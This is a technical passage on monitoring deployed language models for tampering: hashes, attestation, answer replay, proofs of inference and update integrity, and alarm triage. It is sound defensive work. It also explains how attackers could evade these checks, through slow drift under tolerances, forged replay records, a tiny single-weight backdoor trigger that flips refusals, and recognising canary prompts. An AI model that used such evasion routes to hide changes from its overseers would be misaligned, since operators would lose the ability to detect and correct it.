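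Basing the decision to update the reference on something that doesn't adapt is safer. Kloft and Laskov's freeze-and-revert rule, for example, needs stored results that are known to be good. Balachandran built a detector that added an input to its collection only if the input looked unusual compared with a fixed set of ordinary examples. In the main tests, wrong entries made up at most 11.1% of the collection, compared with over 90% without this rule.

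Balachandran's guarantee holds even if an attacker designs the hostile inputs, but it assumes that ordinary inputs still resemble the fixed set, which is not true on the altered-system route. The rule prevented harm but did not make adaptation worthwhile, because the safe detector ranked inputs no better than one that never adapted.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports some of the few recent measurements of updating under attack. According to the paper, the methods that keep malware detectors up to date, including the best one when few labels are available, weren't designed with attackers in mind.

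### References of different ages

Khilar advises providers to keep frozen copies of a reference beside the rolling one, and to check how far the alarm threshold has drifted. Copies of different ages help distinguish slow drift from sudden changes, because the two leave different patterns of gaps. The table compares a steady drift of 0.1 units a day with a single change of 3 units ten days ago, ignoring noise.

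| Age of reference | Gap after steady drift | Gap after one sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 0 |
| 7 days | 0.7 | 0 |
| 30 days | 3 | 3 |
| 180 days | 18 | 3 |

The 30-day reference shows the same gap in both cases, but the other references clearly distinguish them. If the change was sudden, they also narrow down its date, which the operator can look up in the release records. The operator should adjust the old copies for the predicted effects of approved updates.

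### Comparing independent hosts

If several companies host the same open model, each host can serve as a reference for the others. Stability Monitor measures the distance between each host's fingerprint and the pooled fingerprints of all the other hosts, then divides it by the median host's distance. An attacker who slowly alters the model at one host doesn't change the other hosts' fingerprints, so the distance should grow even if that host's own reference has adapted.

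Honest hosts can differ a lot too. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra triggered a change event, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, had none. Hosts also install updates at different times, so one that updates early or late may briefly look like an outlier. The operator therefore also needs release records from the hosts, or at least a long enough history to know how much they normally differ.

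The comparison does not detect changes that affect every host equally, such as a backdoor in the published weights. Several regions of one provider may also not be independent hosts. If they share a system prompt, an insider who edits it changes all of them at once, and their answers still agree.

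## Verifying the model by hashes, hardware and proofs

To find out whether someone has changed a model, an operator can check the files, the machine or the computation instead of judging from the model's answers. Most of these checks compare the system with something fixed, so slow changes are no harder to catch than sudden ones. But each check covers only part of the system, and most need the help of whoever runs the server.

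### Signed hashes

A program on the server can recompute the hashes at any time and compare them with the approved ones in a signed release record. Someone who changes a file can't produce a new record with a valid signature without the approver's key.

The record should cover filters, serving code and routing rules as well as the weights, prompts and settings. A prompt that contains today's date has a different hash every day, so the operator should hash the template and the code that fills it in. Serving code also needs a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into an identical program. Without one, a matching hash shows that the program is the approved file, but not that it was built from the source code that staff reviewed.

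Hash checks compare the deployed model with a signed record, which can be as weak a reference as an adaptive one. If the deployment software automatically signs the hashes of every new build, the check will accept any change. The checking program is also vulnerable, because an attacker who controls the server can make it report the approved hashes whatever the server is running.

### What customers can find out from outside

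A customer has even less evidence, because they can't run the checking program. Cai and colleagues tested other ways a customer could detect a provider secretly serving a cheaper version of a model. Text classifiers failed to spot quantised versions, although in earlier work the same kind of classifier had been about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart.

Asking the model what it was didn't help much either. Models could name their family and developer, but gave correct details such as their size less than 5% of the time. Even the family name became unreliable when a system prompt told other models they were LLaMA. Benchmark scores barely changed when a model was compressed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. Exact comparison of answers found differences even when the model was the same. Over 100 prompts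 at temperature zero, the answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from a local copy.

Logprobs worked better, but a provider can withhold them, and it can send any test prompts it recognises to the genuine model. These problems led Cai and colleagues to recommend trusted hardware.

Border inputs, which need no logprobs, have since made text-only tests more sensitive, but they don't help if the provider recognises the prompts.

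### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the rest of the machine, even an administrator, can't read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it, and that software can hash the model's weights and configuration. The chip then signs a report of these hashes with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, which is called attestation. A customer or auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

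The attestation report can also authenticate a second key, which the server uses to sign each answer. A provider could keep one attested server for auditors and send customers' requests to a different server, but a customer who checks the signature on every answer would notice.

The cost in speed is modest. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 GPU with and without the protection:

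| Simultaneous requests | Increase in time to first token | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 15.4% |
| 64 | 16.2% | 2.9% |

The bigger obstacle is that the provider has to set all this up. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), that means trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. NVIDIA's own white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's protection, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestation therefore protects better against an employee with stolen credentials than against a host who owns the building and the machines.

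An operator can also stop an altered server from running the model. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched a design, described by noze, in which a security chip measures every stage of a server's start-up and a separate key server releases keys only if the measurements match. If the weights are encrypted with those keys, an altered server can't load them.

### Re-running answers on a trusted copy

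An operator with a trusted copy of the model can check real answers after customers have received them. An attacker can't predict which answers the operator will pick, so they can't tamper only with the unchecked ones. If the operator checks 1% of answers at random and the attacker alters 300, the chance that none of the altered ones gets checked is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Checking an answer is also faster than generating it, because a model generates one token at a time but can process a finished answer in a single pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted volunteers' computers, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster.

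That project used a method called TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). Every 32 tokens, the server makes a 258-byte record of the 128 largest numbers in the model's last hidden state, along with their positions. The hidden state is the list of several thousand numbers from which the model calculates the scores for the next token. The server records the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. The verifier then runs the prompt and answer through the trusted copy and compares the numbers. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a series of digits. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents don't match, or if the digits differ too much on average.

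In honest runs with different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents failed to match. When Ong and colleagues added a short system prompt telling the model always to praise tacos, at least 67 failed to match. TOPLOC made no errors in any of their main tests, and recording the numbers took 0.26 milliseconds per token.

But those tests covered large changes: different models, added prompts, and 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. Ong and colleagues say that minor prompt edits and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect, and a slow drift attack consists of such changes. As with any fixed reference, though, the attacker's changes must together stay within the tolerance to go undetected.

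A more serious problem is that a dishonest server can write an answer with an altered model, run the approved model over the finished text, and record the numbers from that second run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that such records show only that the approved model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. This trick doesn't help a host trying to save money, because the host still has to run the full model, but the extra computation may not deter someone who wants to change what the model tells people.

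Token-DiFR checks each token a server chooses. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to every token's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the draw. Suppose the scores for "Yes" and "No" are 2.0 and 1.9, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 and 0.8. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so an honest server at temperature 1 answers "No". If the live server answered "Yes", Token-DiFR records a gap of 0.4. It averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

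With the right model and seed, over 98% of tokens match exactly. The method detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 when measured only over false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Detecting reduced precision in the model's stored working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the basic test reliably detected a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when both sides used the same hardware, but not when Karvonen and colleagues accepted several types of GPU as honest.

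Token-DiFR requires no extra work from the provider, but the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the full prompt, including any hidden system prompt. An operator has all of these. Customers can't use the method on closed models. On open models, they can do without the seed by asking at temperature zero. The server shouldn't choose the seed, because an attacker could then try many seeds and keep the one that gives the answer they want. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test edited system prompts, but replaying the answers with the approved prompt should reveal any edit that changes which tokens the model picks.

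### Proofs of inference

A provider of a closed model can publish a commitment, a short string that binds it to a particular set of weights without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the committed model produced a given answer, and the customer can check the proof without having the weights. Generating these proofs takes much less computation than it used to, but still far more than producing the answer.

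*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable* (November 2026), Solberg reported proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and costs about 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, though, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Song puts the computation FlashProve needs at 71 to 93 times that of simply processing the text.

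Both systems prove the answers of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding depends on the hardware. This version behaves slightly differently from the original. At temperature zero, Sable's whole-number model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider that wants to prove its answers this way therefore has to serve the whole-number version.

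Song's FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking random pieces of the ordinary computation, allowing for rounding. It also commits to the hidden system prompt and checks it in every proof, so an edited prompt fails. Its weakness is that, at the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, even at a weaker security setting.

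*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that gives up more in exchange for speed. The server commits to all its intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a sample of them. But each proof also reveals some of the weights, which a provider of a closed model may not accept.

Proofs take so much computation that a provider can realistically prove only a random sample of its answers, or the ones a customer disputes.

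### Proofs that an update was small

Commitments can also be used to check updates. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) describes how a fine-tuning service can prove that it changed a model only within agreed limits, without revealing the weights. The limit can apply to the change's norm (its overall size), its rank (the number of independent directions it uses, which LoRA keeps low) or the number of weights it alters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof is 3.8 megabytes and takes 8.2 minutes to produce and about a third of a second to check.

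For a series of updates, Shang and Chen suggest chaining the proofs, so that each one compares a version with the version before it. This has the same weakness as an adaptive reference, because all three limits add up:

| Limit on each update | Possible total after ten updates |
|---|---|
| Norm of s | 10s |
| Rank of 8 | Rank of 80 |
| 100 altered weights | 1,000 altered weights |

The remedy for slow drift is to add a second proof at each update, comparing the new version with the first approved one. This needs no new cryptography, because the proof method works for any two committed models.

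A limit on the total change can also distinguish honest updates from an attacker's steady drift. If ten honest updates of size s go in unrelated directions, their combined size is only about √10 s ≈ 3.2s. Ten attacker updates of the same size, all in one direction, add up to 10s. A limit of 5s would therefore allow the honest updates but stop the attacker after five updates. Real honest updates may share a direction, so the owner should measure some before choosing the limit.

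The norm test also has an error. It multiplies the change in each weight by +1 or −1 at random and adds up the results. It does this m times and accepts the update if every total is at most

τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ))

Here ε is the agreed limit and δ is the permitted chance of error. Shang and Chen report that with δ below 2⁻³⁰, the test rejects any change more than 10% over the limit. But if someone changes a single weight, every total has the same magnitude as that change, so the test always accepts it up to τ. With δ = 2⁻³⁰, τ is at least 6.5 times ε for any m. Comparing the average squared total with ε² would fix this, because that average estimates the sum of the squared changes.

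Even a correct limit doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour, as Shang and Chen acknowledge. Suppose an attacker changes one weight by 0.05. The change has a norm of 0.05 and a rank of 1, so it could pass strict limits on norm, rank and the number of weights changed. If that weight's input is close to zero for ordinary prompts but 100 when a trigger phrase appears, the trigger shifts the output by 5, which could be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

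### Checking the training itself

Proof-of-Training-Steps tests whether an update came from the training data the trainer declared. After each step, the trainer hands over the new weights and the batch of examples. An auditor repeats the step, retraining only the last layer or last few layers, and compares the result with the trainer's. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, found this check up to three times as fast as the training step. For most of their models, retraining only the last layer revealed batches in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, but for one model 50% had to be poisoned before the check detected it.

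Their attack results also show that a very small update can plant a backdoor. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a single step on a batch in which a quarter of the examples carried a backdoor. The model then refused 88% of harmless requests that contained the trigger. At their learning rate, one step moves each weight by only about 0.00005.

The auditor starts each check from the previous accepted version, so small undetected differences can build up here too. Direct edits to an early layer are a larger gap, because the last layers still match at that step and the auditor then starts the next check from the edited model. Seddik and colleagues tested poisoned data and hidden extra training steps, but not direct edits like these. They tested the method only on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It also needs identical hardware on both sides and works poorly with LoRA,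 which typically leaves the last layer unchanged.

### What is left for behavioural checks

Ristea and Mavroudis compare attestation with behavioural fingerprinting and recommend using both. Attestation can expose any change to the configuration it covers, even one the provider is trying to hide, but the provider has to cooperate in setting it up. Fingerprinting can be done without the provider's help, but they consider it suited to detecting unintentional changes and much weaker against a motivated adversary, who can tune the altered model to give the expected answers.

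Ristea and Mavroudis assume the adversary is the provider, which sees all the traffic. If the adversary is instead an employee who can't read the traffic or the canary prompts, fingerprints are stronger evidence than they suggest, though still weaker than a matching hash.

The checks also miss different things:

| Change | Hash of the weights | Attestation | Behavioural checks |
|---|---|---|---|
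| Edited weights | Detected | Detected | Detected if the canary answers shift enough |
| Edited system prompt | Missed | Detected if the report covers the prompt | Detected if the canary answers shift enough |
| Some requests sent to another model | Missed | Detected if customers check a signature on every answer | Detected if enough canaries reach the other model |
| Backdoor added before approval | Missed | Missed | Missed unless a test contains the trigger |

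Behavioural checks are most useful for the second and third rows, because few deployments attest their prompts and routing. For example, a canary prompt about sources critical of Elon Musk could have caught the change to Grok in February 2025, and one about South Africa could have caught the change in May.

None of these methods reliably detects a backdoor inserted before the model was approved, and hashes and attestation confirm the compromised model as the approved one. Testing each release against the previous one can reveal side effects of the tampering, but a backdoor that affects only prompts with a secret trigger may cause no side effects. The owner has to prevent the backdoor earlier, by controlling who can alter the training data and the weights before the weights are signed.

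## Finding out what caused an alarm

A behavioural alarm shows that a model's answers have changed, but harmless changes can set it off too. Miao, Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026). They built a test for relays, services that resell access to other companies' models. The test gives a model five simple choices, such as picking a number from a list, 50 times each, and compares the answers with a stored reference. They then kept the model the same and changed only its settings or instructions.

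Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed the test at least 69% of the time after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on answers, but some of these changes made the three other models fail often. When a system prompt asked for lowercase answers or a particular format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time. Miao and colleagues say the test alone can't show whether a failure was caused by a different model, a search tool or some other change to the service.

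### What monitors have found on commercial services

Monitoring of commercial endpoints has turned up many changes and very few explanations.

| Monitor | What it watched | What it flagged | Causes confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 189 endpoints for over four months | 37 changes on 29 endpoints | None |
| B3IT | 53 endpoints for 23 days | Changes on 8 endpoints | One, by a public changelog |
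| Stability Monitor | Kimi K2 at several hosts | Nearly every fingerprint at DeepInfra, none at Moonshot | One, by the host Parasail |

Chauvin and colleagues asked xAI, Fireworks, Lambda and Nebius about earlier suspected changes, but none gave an explanation. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which surprised the researchers because users might expect these to be more stable. Companies other than OpenAI, xAI and Azure ran 152 of the 189 endpoints they monitored, which explains part of the imbalance. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

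In one case, the data suggested a harmless cause. At the host Chutes, the names of a model's most likely tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attributed this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

In B3IT's confirmed case, Together AI replaced the whole model on 29 January 2026 by redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. The company had announced this, but a customer who missed the announcement would have seen only the old name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* suggests that two more of the eight changes may be related to another of Together's redirects, although they happened at other hosts.

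The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 for logprob tracking. B3IT's rule was probably more sensitive, but 23 days is too short for a reliable rate, and the two monitors covered different endpoints.

### Faults that providers were slow to find

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how long an accidental fault can go unnoticed, even by the company that runs the model. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Two more bugs, introduced on 25 and 26 August, corrupted the choice of tokens, sometimes putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

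Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. One bug appeared or disappeared depending on batch size and whether debugging tools were on.

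Canary prompts might have missed the first bug too. If each prompt had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, at least one of 24 daily prompts would have been affected on only about 18% of days, and one odd answer in 24 rarely sets off an alarm. Routing was also "sticky": follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. A monitor that reuses a session could therefore get only faulty answers or only normal ones. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

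A similar problem came up in 2026, in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, traces complaints about worse answers to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for an hour.
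- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short.

The API was unaffected, so canary prompts sent there would have found nothing. Single-question canaries in Claude Code would still have missed the bug of 26 March, because it appeared only after a long pause. Anthropic had tested the instruction of 16 April for weeks without seeing a problem. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction. In both years the cause was approved work that went wrong, though an attacker could have made any of these changes.

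### How few alarms are malicious

Suppose an operator monitors 1,000 endpoints for a year and legitimate changes cause 860 alarms. That is 0.86 per endpoint, the rate from logprob tracking, though nobody knows whether all the changes behind that rate were legitimate. Suppose also that random variation causes 140 false alarms and that the monitor detects 8 of 10 unauthorised changes by attackers. Attackers then caused 8 of the 1,008 alarms, or about 0.8%.

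Suppose that repeating the test eliminates 95% of the random false alarms, release records account for 95% of the legitimate changes, and neither step eliminates an alarm caused by a real attack.

| Alarms left | Legitimate changes | Random variation | Unauthorised changes | Share unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 860 | 140 | 8 | 0.8% |
| After repeating the test | 860 | 7 | 8 | 0.9% |
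| After checking release records | 43 | 7 | 8 | 14% |

Most of the difference comes from the release records, which customers usually can't see. The result also depends heavily on the assumed number of attacks, for which there is no good estimate. If attacks were ten times rarer than assumed, only 1.6% of the remaining alarms would be malicious.

### The order of investigation

Before investigating, the operator should save the raw answers and stop the reference from updating, because an adaptive reference may incorporate the change during the investigation. The operator should then start with the checks that take the least effort.

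1. **Repeat the test** with a larger sample, in new sessions and at different times of day. A single clean repeat isn't enough to dismiss a small change, since Stability Monitor needed 18 fingerprints to detect a slight drop in temperature. It's also worth checking that the monitor itself still works. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when they came through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues used.

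2. **Compare the answers with the original anchor** as well as the latest reference, after adjusting the anchor for approved updates. The combination of results narrows down the cause:

   | Latest reference | Original anchor | Likely explanation |
   |---|---|---|
   | Matches | Matches | False alarm, or a fault that has ended or comes and goes |
   | Differs | Differs | Recent change, perhaps on top of earlier drift |
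   | Matches | Differs | Older change that the reference has absorbed |
   | Differs | Matches | Reversal of a change that the reference had absorbed |

3. **Check release records and other hosts.** Customers can look at changelogs and status pages, though these may not say much. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice of 27 October, at first listed three affected parts of the API and gave no cause. A matching date doesn't clear an alarm by itself, because the approved change must also explain the size and direction of the shift. If several independent hosts changed in the same way, a shared software update or a new version of the model is more likely than an attack on one of them.

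4. **Test the trusted copy on the live system's software**, hardware and settings, changing one of them at a time. If the copy's answers shift in the same way after a software change, that software is the cause, and the operator should check that its hash is on the approved list. If nothing reproduces the shift, the live weights, prompt or routing are the main suspects. The copy needs realistic traffic during this test, because some faults appear only at certain batch sizes.

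5. **Run targeted safety and capability tests** on both the live system and the trusted copy. These should cover what an attacker would want to change, such as refusals, answers on disputed topics and the security of generated code. Small effects need many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77% correct, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator needs about 2,900 answers from each system, or fewer if both get the same questions.

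An operator who already has signs of serious harm should move users to the trusted copy before doing any of this.

Miao and colleagues also offer a way to speed up the fourth step. They store fingerprints of several candidate models and choose the model that makes the live answers most probable. In simulations with 16 models, the method picked the right substitute 98% of the time with five answers per prompt and every time with 30. Like other identity fingerprints, it can't identify an altered model that isn't on its list. But an operator could fill the list with fingerprints of the trusted copy under different conditions, such as the previous release, lower precision or new serving software, though nobody appears to have tested this.

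### How a noisy host gives tampering cover

An endpoint that fluctuates a lot needs a high alarm threshold. Chauvin and colleagues used a rule that sets off an alarm when S, the average shift in logprobs, is above 1.0 and also more than 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. If S normally averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold is 1.0, and a change that raises S to 2.0 sets off the alarm. If S normally averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is 2.9, and the monitor misses a change that raises S to 2.0.

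If a monitor resets its reference after each alarm, frequent alarms can leave it comparing each fingerprint with the one before. At DeepInfra, such a monitor would have replaced its reference almost every time it took a fingerprint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* warns that constant variation in the infrastructure can make it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is "always somewhat unstable".

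Researchers disagree about how much this noise matters. Cai and colleagues concluded that it makes methods based on logprobs fail in production, while Chauvin and colleagues got good results by averaging repeated readings. Averaging works well when the noise differs from one reading to the next, but badly when a host switches hardware for weeks at a time, because all the readings in those weeks are off in the same direction.

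If the noise is independent from day to day and the operator has kept a fixed anchor, it delays the discovery of slow drift but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the operator fits a straight line to n daily readings, each with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the slope is approximately

σ√12 / n^1.5

For a drift of 0.1 points a day, the slope reaches three standard errors after these times:

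| Noise in each reading, σ | Days needed | Total drift by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 22 | 2.2 points |
| 2 points | 35 | 3.5 points |
| 4 points | 56 | 5.6 points |

Four times the noise therefore gives the attacker about two and a half times as long. Moonshot has served Kimi K2 without constant alarms, so a customer who needs reliable monitoring has a reason to choose a quieter host.

### Recognising slow drift in the record

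Slow drift appears as steady movement away from the old anchor in one direction, with no large jump and no release that explains it. If the fingerprint contains many numbers, the operator can compare the total distance from the anchor with the sizes of the individual moves. As with changes to the weights, moves in the same direction add up to a much greater distance than moves in unrelated directions.

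Innocent causes, such as a staged rollout, can leave the same record as an attack. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, about running large open models, reports that the company is extending 8-bit storage of the models' working memory to more of its machines. As more of a customer's requests reach the converted machines, the customer could see a slow, steady shift. Gradual replacement of GPUs, growing traffic that makes batches larger, and new documents in a retrieval system could have similar effects.

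A staged rollout differs from other causes in that every answer comes from either the old version or the new one. Suppose the old version picks the number 7 in 40% of answers and the new one in 10%. If the live system picks it in 31%, the new version is handling 30% of requests, because 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31. This share should be about the same for other prompts, follow the rollout schedule and stop changing at 100%. Miao and colleagues estimated such shares in simulations. With an even split between two models, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200.

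If different prompts imply very different shares of requests going to the second version, a mix of two fixed versions can't explain the drift, and repeated small edits to one model become more likely. However, an attacker could also send a growing share of requests to a single altered model, which would look exactly like a rollout. The operator then has to identify the second version by checking the hashes on the servers that run it and who approved them.
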